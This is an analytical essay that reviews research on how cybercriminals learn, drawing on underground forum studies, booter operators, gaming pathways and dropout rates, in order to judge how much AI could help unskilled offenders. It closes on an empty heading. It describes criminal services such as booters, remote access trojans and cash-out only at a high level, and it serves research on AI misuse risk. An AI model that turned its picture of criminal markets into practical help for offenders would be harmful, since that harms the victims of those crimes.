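# How cybercriminals learn their skills, and what that means for estimates of AI uplift

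## Cybercriminals, their forums and the meaning of uplift

Cybercrime is crime committed with or against computers, such as breaking into a company's network, selling stolen passwords, knocking a website offline or running a romance scam. Some offenders write their own attack software, but many others use tools, guides and services made by other people. They find much of this on underground forums, which are websites where members discuss and trade in hacking and fraud. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments and AI companies have tried to estimate how much more harm unskilled people could do with an AI model's help. Any such estimate includes a guess about what was stopping those people before. Criminologists and computer scientists had already spent years collecting evidence on that, much of it from the forums.

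### Kinds of offender

Novices have little or no technical skill in attacking computer systems. Forum users call a novice who runs other people's tools without understanding them a "script kiddie", or "skid". A newcomer is anyone who has recently joined a forum, and may already be a good programmer. Skilled developers write malicious software or find the weaknesses it depends on. Service sellers run a criminal tool for paying customers, and may be better at customer support than at coding. Organised groups divide the work of larger crimes, such as ransomware (locking a victim's files and demanding payment), among their members. State hackers are backed by a government that can fund them and wait for results.

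Officials tend to divide the range into fewer groups. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used three tiers. The top tier was highly capable states. The middle tier included other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime groups. The bottom tier included less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause.

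Forum studies mostly cover novices, developers and service sellers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) explicitly excludes organised crime groups and state hackers. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) gives an economic argument for why better-organised offenders stay out of view. It looked at the open chat channels where people then traded stolen identities and criminal tools. Buyers there kept meeting cheats known as "rippers", which in effect taxed every deal. Offenders in gangs or alliances avoided this tax, which left the open channels to newcomers without skills or allies and the rippers who came to cheat them. Herley and Florêncio reasoned from basic economics and did not count offenders, and forums now have reputation scores and dispute sections meant to limit cheating, so the split between organised offenders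 and newcomers is probably less clean than they suggested.

### From hobbyists to a service market

According to Hughes and colleagues, few people committed computer crimes in the 1980s and early 1990s, and most of them were fairly good at it. They met on early electronic bulletin boards, built their own tools and admired technical mastery. The web brought in more people during the 1990s, and the communities came to resemble a craft trade. A small elite wrote the tools. Younger apprentices, known as skids, used these tools, and some later learned how they worked.

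Then developers began to sell their tools. The tools were hard to use, so a side trade grew up in helping buyers configure them, and developers eventually found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. In this model, called cybercrime-as-a-service, the customer rents or buys a working criminal service instead of building the tool. Since the 2000s, specialists have taken over single steps of a crime. One group breaks into networks and sells the access, while another rents out a botnet (a collection of hijacked computers). Some of the people who operate these services earn low wages and have almost no technical skill. *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings* (Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán, 2021) tracks supply and demand for such services through 11 years of posts on Hack Forums, one of the largest and oldest English-language hacking forums. Jack Hughes's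 doctoral thesis, *Computational criminology* (2023), traces a drift towards money-driven crime on one large forum, both among individual members and across the forum as a whole.

Cybercriminals develop very little new attack technology. Academics, security companies and government agencies discover most new classes of weakness, and the underground adapts what they publish or what industry already uses. So an unskilled person faced a very different obstacle in 2021 than in 1988, even before chatbots could help.

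### What a forum looks like and how researchers read it

An underground forum looks much like a forum about cars, and often runs on the same off-the-shelf software. *CrimeBB* (Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual layout as a set of boards on topics such as hacking or gaming, where members start threads and others reply. Most of these forums are on the ordinary web, and visitors can see part of them, but full access usually requires registration. Some sections are open only to members who pay a fee or earn access by posting. The forums also have marketplaces, and because everyone uses a pseudonym, members rate one another with reputation points. Administrators ban some of the more obviously illegal offers, so deleted posts and expelled members are common.

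Much of the talk on these forums has nothing to do with hacking. When Pastrana and colleagues copied Hack Forums, the boards in its "Hack" category held 5.9 million of the 39.4 million posts, about 15%. The marketplace boards held 9.5 million, and the "Common" category held 12.7 million.

That copy became the core of CrimeBB, the research archive of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre at the University of Cambridge. CrimeBB began with about 48 million posts from four forums. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports that by 2025 the archive held more than 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages, the oldest from 2002. A companion collection, CrimeCC, has 14 million messages from 1,521 chat channels, though authors sometimes use the name CrimeBB for both. The Centre's software logs in through accounts that staff registered by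 hand, and copies new posts at a human pace so that moderators do not block it. It saves the text and only notes where images and attachments were. Academics can use the archive under a legal agreement.

Researchers can't read 129 million posts, so they have to select which ones to study. The 2026 study by Hughes and colleagues shows the usual steps. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI model write it) and found 808,526 threads that contained at least one. Dropping those that began before November 2022 left 97,895. They then ran a topic model, a program that groups texts of similar meaning without a preset list of subjects. It produced 122 topics, and the researchers judged 11 of them to be about AI. As a check, they looked at six boards they knew to be about AI and found that the model had not assigned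 43.7% of the threads there to any topic.

Two researchers then read and labelled 3,203 threads by hand. Some were chosen at random, some by topic, and some because an AI model had flagged them as being about vibe coding. The flagged threads were longer and more obviously relevant, but the team warns that on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because they came from a small corner of the discussion and left out the more common uses of AI. Keywords have problems too. *Cambridge Cybercrime Conference 2025* (Hughes, 2025) describes a project in which Marre Slikker asked security experts about the human weaknesses that hackers exploit and built a list of 328 search terms from their answers. The topic model she then ran on CrimeBB posts returned mostly superficial results and general chatter.

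Network analysis maps who talks to whom. Researchers treat each member as a point, draw lines between members who reply to each other, and look for clusters or for people with many connections. Forums have no friends list, so the lines are guesses; two people in one thread may never have noticed each other. In *Can We Unmask the Underground?*, Amadou, Fouad and Motii (2026) point out that the method also favours busy members. They grouped members of three forums by the similarity of what they wrote, and found specialised groups of fewer than 100 people that the usual methods overlook. On Hack Forums, they found some groups nearly a year before those groups could be detected from reply patterns.

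It is unclear how far this evidence can be trusted. In *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research*, Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues (2024) surveyed 99 articles and concluded that research on cybercrime communities is often more art than science. About 96% of the articles dealt with English-language forums, and about three quarters did not check their results against any outside source.

### What forum data miss

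Most of the forums that researchers study are open to anyone, so closed groups hardly appear in the data. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil spent five years quietly copying one closed Russian-English hacking forum and gathered 1.3 million posts, to their knowledge the largest such collection open to researchers. Even on open forums, much of the activity happens in private messages. In *Under the Underground* (2018), researchers tried to predict those messages from public posts. Even when they read the posts themselves, they often could not tell whether a given message was a reply to one.

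Cybercriminals who succeed have little reason to post about it. The 2024 survey by Hughes and colleagues gives the example of forum discussions on how to configure Zeus, a program for stealing banking details. Skilled offenders who were careful about their own security were probably absent from those threads, while newcomers were more willing to ask questions. The threads also leave out lurkers, who read but never post.

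One person can also have several accounts. Pastrana and colleagues found about 8,300 Hack Forums usernames that also existed on a game-hacking forum. Some of those matches will be coincidences, and others will be the same person using both forums. Sellers sometimes trade with their own dummy accounts to build a reputation.

Forum members also boast, and sellers gain from overstating their business. An advertised price may be well above what anyone paid. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), a review of research on offenders, raises the same doubt about anonymous surveys, where nobody can verify the skill people claim. Other sources are not obviously better, since many studies asked students or young people about minor or loosely defined offences, and police files contain relatively few prosecutions.

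The forums are also becoming less active. In October 2016 Hack Forums closed the section where members sold denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a website offline), and that community scattered across Discord servers and Telegram chats. Pankow and colleagues report a wider decline in forum activity, with signs that people are moving to chat channels. *TeleHunt* (2026) explains that Telegram groups may be public, open only through an invitation link, or subject to an administrator's approval. Researchers therefore cannot be sure they have found the groups that matter.

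These gaps matter less for a question about novices than for one about ransomware gangs, because novices ask for help in public. The harder problem is knowing why a newcomer stops posting. They may have given up, moved to Telegram, opened another account or started to earn money. AI makes this problem worse, because someone who asks a chatbot a question may never ask it on a forum. Hughes and colleagues argue in their study of AI use that researchers would still see traces if AI tools worked well for crime, because members would sell them, adapt them and write guides to them. That is a good argument about anything people can sell, but it is weaker for someone who privately learns a skill from a chatbot and has nothing to advertise.

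### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same person would achieve without it. Without AI, the attacker still has search engines, tutorials, ready-made tools and other people, so these are part of the baseline.

Suppose a woman who has never programmed wants a website for her choir. She could have a working site by Sunday night using a search engine, a free template and help from her cousin. With an AI model, she could have the same site by Saturday lunchtime, so the uplift is a day and a half. An evaluator who looked only at the finished site might wrongly credit the AI with all of it, even though she would have had a site anyway. If her cousin were away and she would have given up without the AI, the same AI would give her much more uplift.

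AI can help her through teaching, assistance or replacement, and the easiest way to tell these apart is to imagine that the AI goes offline the following week. After teaching, she can build the next website alone because she has learned how websites work. After assistance, she is roughly back where she began, though she worked faster or better while she had the AI. With replacement, she never did the work herself, because she asked for a choir website and an agent (an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a sequence of actions with little human direction) wrote the pages and put them online.

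This distinction matters in practice for crime. AI companies rely on guardrails, which make a model refuse harmful requests or let the company block them. Closing an offender's account can end assistance and replacement, at least until the offender finds another model, but the offender keeps what they have learned. Evidence about one kind of help also does not apply to another. Even if forum members found chatbots to be poor teachers, an agent could still do the job for a customer who learns nothing.

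In January 2024 NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* predicted more effective attacks from relatively unskilled offenders because AI was "lowering the barrier of entry". But novices may face several barriers. Hughes and colleagues think technical skill matters rather little in a market full of ready-made tools. They see the tedious work of administration, customer management and cash-out (turning stolen data or funds into money the offender can spend) as a key barrier to growth. A novice may also lack contacts or patience. An AI model that writes good code helps someone who was stuck on the code, but does little for someone who cannot get the money out. The uplift from AI therefore depends on which obstacle stops novices and whether AI removes it.

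## How newcomers learn from other people, tutorials and practice

Learning to commit cybercrime means learning several things. For example, a teenager who wants to run a booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, needs to know facts such as what booters are and where people advertise them. He needs enough practice to build a website and keep it running, and enough judgement to tell good advice from bad and honest sellers from cheats. Contacts also help, such as a friend who can code. And he has to feel comfortable taking money to knock strangers offline.

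Facts are the easiest thing for newcomers to get from a web page. Skill takes repetition, and judgement takes either a lot of failures or someone experienced to ask. Contacts and attitudes come mostly from other people, and criminologists have studied that side of learning most.

### Learning from people who already offend

The best-known theory of how people learn to offend is differential association, which the American criminologist Edwin Sutherland developed in the first half of the twentieth century. As *Exploring the provision of online booter services* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2016) summarises it, people learn crime as they learn anything else, by spending time with others in close personal groups. They pick up techniques, and also motives, excuses and attitudes. Sutherland called these attitudes "definitions", and thought that a person offends once the definitions in favour of breaking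 the law outweigh those against it. In his theory, contact with others has more influence if it starts early, lasts long, or is frequent or intense.

Sutherland did not specify how people learn to commit crime. Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers began to develop an explanation, social learning theory, in the 1960s. It holds that people imitate others, repeat what brings them rewards and stop doing what brings them trouble. On a forum, the reward may be money, a reputation point or a stranger's thanks.

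In 1957, Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that offenders also learn excuses that ease their guilt, which they called techniques of neutralisation. An offender may tell himself that nobody got hurt, that the victim deserved it or that his accusers are worse. These excuses are probably easier to make online, where the offender never sees the victim.

Surveys fit the theory fairly well. Hutchings and Clayton cite a 1993 study by Richard Hollinger, who found that people with more friends who broke into computer accounts were more likely to report doing it themselves. Thomas Holt and colleagues found a similar link among students in 2012. But teenagers who like hacking also look for friends who like hacking, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the friends or the hacking came first.

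### How booter operators got started

Hutchings and Clayton questioned active offenders who ran booter websites. Between July and September 2014 they searched for every booter they could find and listed 63 websites, run by perhaps 40 to 50 people. They contacted 51 of the sites, mostly through forms meant for customers, and 13 people responded, 11 through an online survey and two in live online interviews. A 25% response rate is good for active offenders, though the 13 who answered may differ from those who did not.

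Nine of the ten who gave their age were between 16 and 24, and eight of the ten were students. Friends had brought several of them into the business. One, who was getting interested in web development, helped design the site when a close friend started a booter. Others came across booters through gaming or started as customers. One tried them on game servers he hosted, saw there was money in it, and ended up running three booters. Another rented an existing attack system until he understood how it worked, then paid someone to set up his own.

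Some operators had skipped much of the technical learning. Of the eight who explained where their website's code came from, three had written it without help. The other five had used or studied someone else's code, worked with partners or paid a programmer. One had paid $40 for what he called a "pretty sloppy job", and thought customers cared mainly about how the site looked. Hutchings and Clayton point out that operators also needed to know that a market for attacks existed and how to make money from it. They learned much of this from friends and gaming communities.

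The operators' answers about right and wrong look like neutralisation, meaning excuses that make an offence feel acceptable. Eight operators gave network testing as their main purpose, though respondents readily acknowledged that customers used the services to attack other people. Only one of ten thought running a booter should be illegal. However, Hutchings and Clayton suspect that some people took part in the study to defend themselves, and an excuse an operator gives a researcher in 2014 is weak evidence of what made him comfortable starting in 2012.

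### What Hack Forums members asked over the years

Forum posts are dated, and people did not write them for researchers. In *Characterizing Eve* (2018), Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues used CrimeBB to follow offenders on Hack Forums over more than ten years. Their data covered 572,000 accounts and more than 30 million posts.

The researchers identified 130 "key actors", meaning members with links to cybercrime such as selling malware or running booters. They took 49 names from reports of arrests and prosecutions and got nine more from the security company Flashpoint. They found another 22 by checking whom these members talked to most. They also searched the forum for remote access trojans (malicious programs that give an attacker control of someone else's computer) and found 35 people who had written or redistributed them. The last 15 came from members' own lists of popular tools and services.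 The researchers could match 113 of the 130 to accounts in the data. The others may have changed their usernames or lost their accounts.

To track interests, the team scored each member's activity on each board, counting a new thread as three replies. They then compared scores from the year of a member's first post, the year of the last post, and the time between. Overall, key actors were most interested in hacking, the marketplace and general chat. Their interest in gaming fell over time, while their interest in coding and technology rose slightly. These changes are fairly small, and some of them may reflect teenagers growing up.

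Pastrana and colleagues also describe members they call "teachers", who write tutorials on how to set up and use attack tools, and some of whom run a help desk. The team did not count the teachers, so it is unclear how many newcomers depended on one.

The most direct evidence about learning comes from the questions members asked. The team trained a program to recognise threads in which members asked for information. About 88% of the threads it picked out were questions, and it found about 85% of the questions in the test set. The team then applied it to the 34 key actors who had posted for at least four years. Most of the 34 had asked more than half of their questions by the end of their second year. A few were still asking at a similar rate after five or six years.

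These people may have needed less help as they learned, but the figures would look much the same if they had simply become less active. If a member writes 100 posts in each of his first two years and 50 in each of the next two, and one post in five is always a question, he asks 40 of his 60 questions in the first two years. His posts are just as likely to be questions at the end as at the start. Ruling this out would require knowing what share of each year's posts were questions, but the published result gives only the share of all questions that were asked in each year.

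The result also lacks a comparison with ordinary members, who may ask most of their questions early too. Someone who stops asking in public may have found people to ask in private. The 34 had all stayed for years, so the result leaves out the many newcomers who leave early. Still, people who went on to make or sell criminal tools had asked other members for information, sometimes for years. "Help" was among the most typical words in threads started by 45 of the key actors, though some of them may have been offering it. "Rat", the forum's abbreviation for remote access trojan, was among the most typical words for 46.

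The team did compare key actors with everyone else when they tried to predict who would become one. Their statistical model used data on about 245,000 members, including how much each had posted on different boards and how others had rated them. It correctly picked out 12 of 108 key actors, with hardly any false alarms. One of the stronger predictors was a measure borrowed from academic publishing, in which a member scores ten if ten of their threads each drew at least ten replies. Each extra point raised the odds of being a key actor by about 20%, while each extra post on the gaming boards lowered them by about 0.6%. The model missed the other 96 key actors, so most of them did not stand out much on these measures.

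### Routes from gaming into crime

Gaming comes up often in accounts of how young hackers start. The UK National Crime Agency interviewed offenders for *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), and many of them had begun on websites about cheating in games or modifying them, according to the BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*. The agency acknowledged that it had interviewed relatively few people.

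The National Crime Agency's second assessment, *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), describes a common sequence. An opponent uses a booter to knock a child out of an online game. The child looks up how it happened, experiments with the same kind of tool and then uses it on others, for revenge or to win. Some children start similarly after someone takes over their gaming or social media account. Children can also learn to code by modifying games. Many gaming forums share a website with a hacking forum, which makes hacking forums easy for curious players to find.

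Of 67 young people whom the agency studied in connection with denial-of-service incidents, only eight (12%) went on to more serious cyber offences. The agency thinks that curiosity, growing skill and social networks led them there, and that recognition and a sense of belonging were probably key motives. In 2019, 59% of British children aged 5 to 15 played games online, and the vast majority of players never commit cybercrime, so a history of gaming is a very weak predictor of whether a teenager will offend.

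*From playing games to committing crimes* (Hughes, Collier and Hutchings, 2019) studies MultiPlayer Game Hacking, a forum where members discuss how to cheat in online games. The forum had more than 478,000 members, about 84,000 of whom had posted more than five times. The researchers had little information about arrests, so they picked 84 key actors by hand. Their definition of a key actor was looser than the one for Hack Forums. It included people who advertised booters or wrote tutorials on breaking into accounts, and people who taught others to get around anti-cheating software, which may be legal.

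Hughes, Collier and Hutchings grouped forum members by how their posting changed over five years. One group of 89 members posted very heavily about gaming, peaked, and then settled at a lower, steady level, and 19 of them were key actors. On the general discussion boards, 17 of the 55 members with this pattern were key actors. Most key actors were not very active in the hacking section. Hughes, Collier and Hutchings suggest that posting in the social areas is an important part of how people become involved.

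That would fit social learning theory well, but the key actors were likely to look sociable because of how the researchers selected them. The researchers looked for key actors in busy threads with positive replies, and chose 25 partly because they often talked to other key actors. The forum is also for gamers, so it can't show whether gamers are more likely than other people to turn to crime.

An interest in cheating at games can also lead to a lawful job. In Axios' *How Discord has become a hacker hotbed* (2024), Jeremy Kirk of the security company Intel 471 says that many people in computer security are former gamers who wanted to cheat and became curious about how software works.

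Other newcomers arrive with no interest in games or technology. In *Exploring Masculinities and Perceptions of Gender in Online Cybercrime Subcultures*, Bada, Chua and colleagues collected 491,361 posts that mentioned women or gender on a large English-language forum, and read several hundred of them closely. Many came from men whose first act on the forum was to ask for help getting into a girlfriend's account. The search terms would have over-represented such posts, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of newcomers arrive this way. Established members looked down on these requests because they were common, weren't real hacking in their view, and came from men who showed no interest in learning.

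### How forum members solve problems together

A newcomer who asks for help may get contempt, but some places are friendlier. In a 2025 article in the journal *Deviant Behavior*, Warkentin, Décary-Hétu and Frank analysed 467 questions and 518 replies from eight Telegram channels about malware. People usually answered, and their answers were likely to be helpful. Some replies pointed to a resource or asked for more detail, while others offered a service or criticised the question. Few people used the channels to learn.

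Flare's *Where Do Malicious Actors Learn Their Skills?* has figures on whether replies on criminal forums work. Flare is a security company that monitors these forums. The figures come from its earlier blog post, *Private forums increase transmission of knowledge by malicious actors* (2021), which cites an academic paper for its method but none for its results. The method is a 2001 model that Randy Garrison and colleagues developed to study online education. It divides a discussion into four stages: someone asks a question, others suggest solutions, members test the suggestions, and the group arrives at a solution. Flare applied the model to the sections for learning criminal techniques on one public forum and one private forum.

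| | Public forum | Private forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threads in which members tested a solution | 11% | 40% |
| Threads that reached a solution | 8% | 37% |
| Average time to a solution | 196 days | 60 days |
| Average messages to a solution | 2.2 | 4.6 |

In almost nine out of ten threads on the public forum, nobody reported trying anything. Most of the threads that got as far as testing also reached a solution. If that is right, a novice who asked in public might get suggestions but usually had to find out alone which of them worked, and reading more suggestions would not have helped much with that.

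I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, but they deserve some scrutiny because they are so easy to repeat.

 

Flare gives no thread counts, and its post ends by recommending services like its own. A member who succeeds with a suggestion may never report it, which would make public forums look worse than they are. An average of 2.2 messages also leaves little room for four separate stages. Some of the missing discussion probably happened in private messages.

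The gap between the two forums is also hard to interpret. Private forums typically admit people who pay, prove their expertise or get an introduction from a member. Their members may solve more problems because they knew more when they joined.

### Training inside criminal groups

Organised groups can train people without using a forum. Manatova and colleagues (2024) note that the infrastructure behind larger criminal services is not visible on forums, and outsiders mostly learn about it through leaks. The best-known leaks concern Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware group. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate published instruction manuals the group gave its partners. In early 2022 someone leaked a large collection of its internal chats, which showed a business with managers, salaried staff and recruiters.

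Recruits to such a group have written procedures to follow and colleagues to ask. They can also specialise and leave the tasks they haven't learned to others. They are still learning from other offenders, as Sutherland described, but in a way that resembles learning a job more than a hobby. One group's leaked files can't show how common such training is, or how much recruits already knew when they joined.

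The National Crime Agency judged in 2022 that the most sophisticated hacking forums were exclusively Russian-language, which probably kept out most British offenders. Translation software makes those forums easier to read, but it probably helps less when a newcomer needs a member to vouch for them.

### Did novices lack information?

Newcomers mostly did not need direct help from other people to commit basic offences. The National Crime Agency's 2017 report, as recounted in Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?*, found that people could get booters and remote access trojans with step-by-step tutorials at little or no cost. In 2022 the agency was "almost certain" (at least 95% on its scale) that such tools and instructional videos had lowered the barrier to entry. Young offenders often learned to use the tools from video sites before talking to anyone on a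 forum.

A video was often enough to get someone started with a ready-made tool, which is evidence against the view that every newcomer needs a mentor. But most of the cases that reached the agency's cybercrime unit were low-skilled offences of this kind, so they show less about how people learn to break into a network.

Criminal material has remained easy to find. *DarkGram* (Saha Roy, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, 2024) examined 339 Telegram channels that shared stolen passwords, pirated software, hacking tools and similar material between February and May 2024. The channels had 23.8 million followers in total, but one person can follow several channels, and following one takes no skill or effort.

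Even with so much material available, people still asked others for files and help. In Bada and colleagues' sample, most posts containing the phrase "thanks in advance" were requests for pictures of women, often for use in scams against men. Other people had technical problems they could not solve alone. A tutorial gives everyone the same instructions, and a beginner whose screen shows something different may not know what to do next. An AI model can respond to that particular problem at any hour and without contempt, so it could plausibly replace some of the help people used to seek on forums, although its answer can be wrong and a beginner may be unable to tell.

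Many of the men who wanted to get into a girlfriend's account wanted someone to do it for them rather than learn how. Tutorials already existed, and other members pointed them towards easy tools.

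## Where most newcomers stop

Most people who post on an underground forum do so a few times and then stop. If they stop because they find hacking too hard, an AI model that supplied the missing skill could turn many of them into working criminals. But people also stop for reasons that have little to do with skill, and forum data rarely show why someone stopped.

### Four outcomes

Some newcomers lose interest. Others settle for easy tools. They rent a booter or buy a ready-made scam, get what they wanted and see no need to learn more. Some get stuck because they want to commit a more ambitious crime but lack the skill. Others move out of sight, into private criminal groups or legal work such as testing companies' security.

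These cases differ in what would happen if the person suddenly gained all the technical skill they lacked. Someone who has lost interest would do nothing with it, and someone who has settled would carry on renting the booter. Someone who was stuck would go ahead with the crime. Someone who moved out of sight already had the skill, or was acquiring it where researchers could not see. Lack of skill is the direct obstacle only for people who are stuck.

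The war in Ukraine provided an unusually clear case of lost interest. In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) tracked denial-of-service attacks and web defacements, in which someone breaks into a website and replaces its content with their own message. Russian sites accounted for 0.60% of the defacements they recorded on 23 February 2022 and 14.48% the next day, when Russia invaded. A Telegram channel backed by the Ukrainian state gave its more than 200,000 subscribers guides, tools and lists of targets. Within a few weeks, interest in both kinds of attack had clearly fallen. Both are easy to carry out with ready-made tools, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop.

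Legal work is harder to spot, because a forum member who leaves for a job in computer security looks the same as one who gave up. For *Hacker journeys*, Machande, Joinson and Smith (2025) interviewed seven former hackers, all of whom still worked in IT and used their skills legally. Some of those who leave therefore had plenty of skill, though seven interviews are too few to show how common this path is.

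Joeri Loggen, Asier Moneva and Rutger Leukfeldt reviewed 86 documents on hacking, malware and denial-of-service attacks, and found that people stop offending partly because they weigh the drawbacks against the benefits and partly because they grow up. Difficulty could be one of those drawbacks. However, the finding is about people who had already offended, and many newcomers never offend.

### How soon people leave

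In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied Dread, a large English-language dark web forum that works much like Reddit. They started from its fraud board, listed the 20 boards its members mentioned most often, and dropped those that were too general, too quiet or tied to a particular marketplace. That left nine boards with 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, written between February 2018 and January 2026.

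The researchers sorted the nine boards into six stages of a fraud: technical capability, obtaining stolen data, sharing techniques, forging identity documents, exploiting banks, and extraction, which covers money laundering and cash-out. Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6% were active in only one stage. The 8.8% active in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of the content, and their median tenure, from first contribution to last, was 206 days. The other 46,293 accounts had a median tenure of less than a day and a median of two posts or comments.

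Sundriyal and colleagues call the typical user a specialist in a single community, which seems too strong a term for someone who may have asked one question and left. The contrast between the two groups also comes partly from how the researchers defined them, since an account with two contributions cannot appear in three stages.

At the other extreme, 89 accounts were active in all three later stages and at least one earlier stage. They made up 0.18% of users but wrote 6.8% of the content, and their median tenure was more than two years. They may be the most accomplished fraudsters on the forum. They could also be moderators or people who enjoy giving advice, since users can post on a board about forged passports without having forged one.

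The study also concludes that the people who forge documents, exploit banks and launder money form separate groups, which share fewer members than would be expected by chance. If so, a newcomer would struggle to find anyone who could guide them through a whole fraud. But the researchers' estimate of the overlap expected by chance appears to ignore the size of the boards. It is about 895 shared users for the hacking and laundering boards and about 892 for the banking and laundering boards, although the hacking board has seven times as many users as the banking board. A simple calculation that allows for size gives about 140 shared users for banking and laundering. The actual number was 259, so these groups are probably less separate than the study suggests.

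People left Hack Forums quickly too. In *Digital Drift and the Evolution of a Large Cybercrime Forum* (2023), Hughes and Hutchings examined its posts from 2007 to 2020. About 602,000 accounts posted in fewer than 12 different months, and only 38,815, or 6%, posted in 12 or more. Pastrana and colleagues matched 113 key actors to accounts, a small number even compared with those 38,815.

Newcomers also became less likely to stay. Of the people who joined in 2009, 37% were still posting the following year, compared with 13% of those who joined in 2018. (The figure for 2019 was 10%, but the data for 2020 were incomplete.) Tools and tutorials did not become scarcer over that decade, and services that needed no skill became common. If difficulty had been the main reason people left, retention should have risen. This is only weak evidence against the skill explanation, though, because Discord and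 Telegram were drawing people away from forums in the same years.

Defacement archives provide a check on evidence from conversation because they record offences. Hackers report their own defacements to these archives to gain a reputation. NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, describes a study of 66,553 hackers who reported 2.7 million defacements between 2010 and 2017. Most were active for only a limited time, and 2.9% of them carried out 68.5% of the defacements, so offending, like conversation, is concentrated among a few people.

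A smaller study found more persistence. According to Dark Reading's *How Noob Website Hackers Can Become Persistent Threats*, it followed 241 new hackers through their first year, in which they defaced 39,428 websites. A research summary on the blog of the security company LevelBlue says 28.8% attacked rarely, 23.9% started fast and tailed off, 25.8% attacked more and more often, and 21.5% were a persistent threat. So nearly half kept going or sped up. But all of them had managed a first offence, which most forum newcomers may never do, and much of the dropping out probably happens before that point.

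### Drifting towards money

In the 1960s, David Matza argued that people drift in and out of crime without committing themselves to it. Andrew Goldsmith and Russell Brewer applied this idea to the internet in 2015 and called it digital drift. Online, a person can enter a criminal setting within minutes, try something, and leave without having to explain themselves to anyone.

Hughes and Hutchings used this idea to study what people did on Hack Forums after joining. Among those who joined in 2010, 20.9% posted on the Beginner Hacking board in their first month, but only 2.3% did so six months later. By then the general chat board was the most popular, followed by boards for buying and selling. People who joined in 2019 were interested in money from the start. Their most popular board in the first month, used by 12.5% of them, was about a fraud in which offenders use intimate images to get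 money from victims. Only 8.3% posted on Beginner Hacking.

Members who were active for at least 12 months typically made their last post in the marketplace, while those who stayed for less time typically made theirs on a hacking board. This difference doesn't show that the first group settled for trade or that the second failed at hacking. Many short-stay members posted only once, so their last post was also their first and shows only where they started. A long-standing member who posts in the marketplace might be reselling someone else's tool or selling malware they learned to write.

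Other evidence makes it more plausible that settling is common. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against booters, reports that Hack Forums is no longer a hub for technically driven cybercrime and that service models now predominate there. A person who can rent an attack has little reason to spend months learning how it works. The study also reports that most users of the forum cannot be shown to be involved in any crime.

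### The bored booter operator

Some people who run these services fit several outcomes at once. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed booter administrators in eleven sessions and searched CrimeBB for similar accounts. They found that the work was mostly keeping servers running, answering complaints and replacing accounts that payment companies had closed. It attracted people at first because it brought in money for little effort, and one interviewee said he could sit in his chair and smoke weed while the service ran.

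The appeal did not last. A former booter operator said of the work that "you learn nothing new and don't go much of anywhere". Another quit after almost a year, saying, "It wasn't challenging enough at all." Other hackers also had little respect for the work, because they admire technical skill and tend to notice an administrator only when something breaks.

The second operator had settled for a business that needed little skill, then lost interest in it. He was arguably also stuck, since the job taught him nothing that would have led to a better one. If he had suddenly become an expert programmer, he might have stayed and written attack tools, because he wanted a challenge. Or he might have found a legal job that paid more. His reason for leaving depends on what else he could have done, which a record of his posts would not show.

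In a summary of the research on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the team says that people leave cybercrime far more often because of burnout than because of the justice system. A few bored operators who have the skill and drive start developing their own exploits, but most burn out. This suggests that skill alone would have kept some operators in the business, but not the many who also lacked drive.

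### Looking for people who are stuck

To count people who are stuck, researchers would need to measure both skill and ambition. Ruellan, Labrèche and Paquet-Clouston (2024) came closest in *Identifying Key Expert Actors in Cybercrime Forums Based on their Technical Expertise*. They collected posts that mentioned a known software weakness by its catalogue number, written by 4,441 people across 124 forums. After they removed very common types of attack and anyone with fewer than four relevant posts, 359 people remained.

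The researchers estimated each person's skill from the weaknesses that person mentioned, using ratings of how much skill the related attacks require. The ratings come from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods. They measured commitment by how far a person's posts concentrated on one family of attacks. Only 14 people, or 3.9%, counted as professionals, with high skill and high commitment. Another 31.2% were skilled but less committed, 10.0% were committed but less skilled, and 54.9% were amateurs, who were less skilled and less committed.

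The 10% (36 people) who concentrate on one kind of attack but have not reached a high level are the closest these studies come to a count of people who are stuck. But the measure of skill is loose. It credits a beginner who asks how a difficult attack works, and it leaves out an expert who never mentions catalogue numbers. People who concentrate on one kind of attack also may not want to get better at it, and some of the 36 may have been earning well from simple methods. *Criminal expertise and hacking efficiency* (2024) cites earlier research in which financially motivated hackers could be either fast and unsophisticated or slow and sophisticated.

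The skilled but less committed group also includes 21 people who scored high on both skill and commitment but posted on only one day, writing about five technical posts each. They may have moved to a private forum or been using a disposable account. Ruellan and colleagues acknowledge that security analysts and police investigators could also be in this group. These people are unlikely to have left because hacking was too hard, but a simple count of active days would put them with the newcomers who gave up.

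Posts on Dread's laundering board drew an average of 5.91 comments each, the highest of the six stages, compared with 4.49 across all nine boards and 3.38 on the banking board. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest three explanations. Every laundering problem is different, so a general tutorial may not be enough. The board is small, which may encourage people to answer one another. Mistakes can lose money or leave a traceable transaction, so people may check advice more carefully.

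The researchers say they cannot choose between these explanations without reading the threads. Their figures are some evidence against the second, since the banking board had even fewer participants and drew far fewer replies. If the first or third is right, people need a lot of help with moving money. They would then be likely to get stuck there, although a long discussion may also mean that somebody solved the problem.

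### What people keep private

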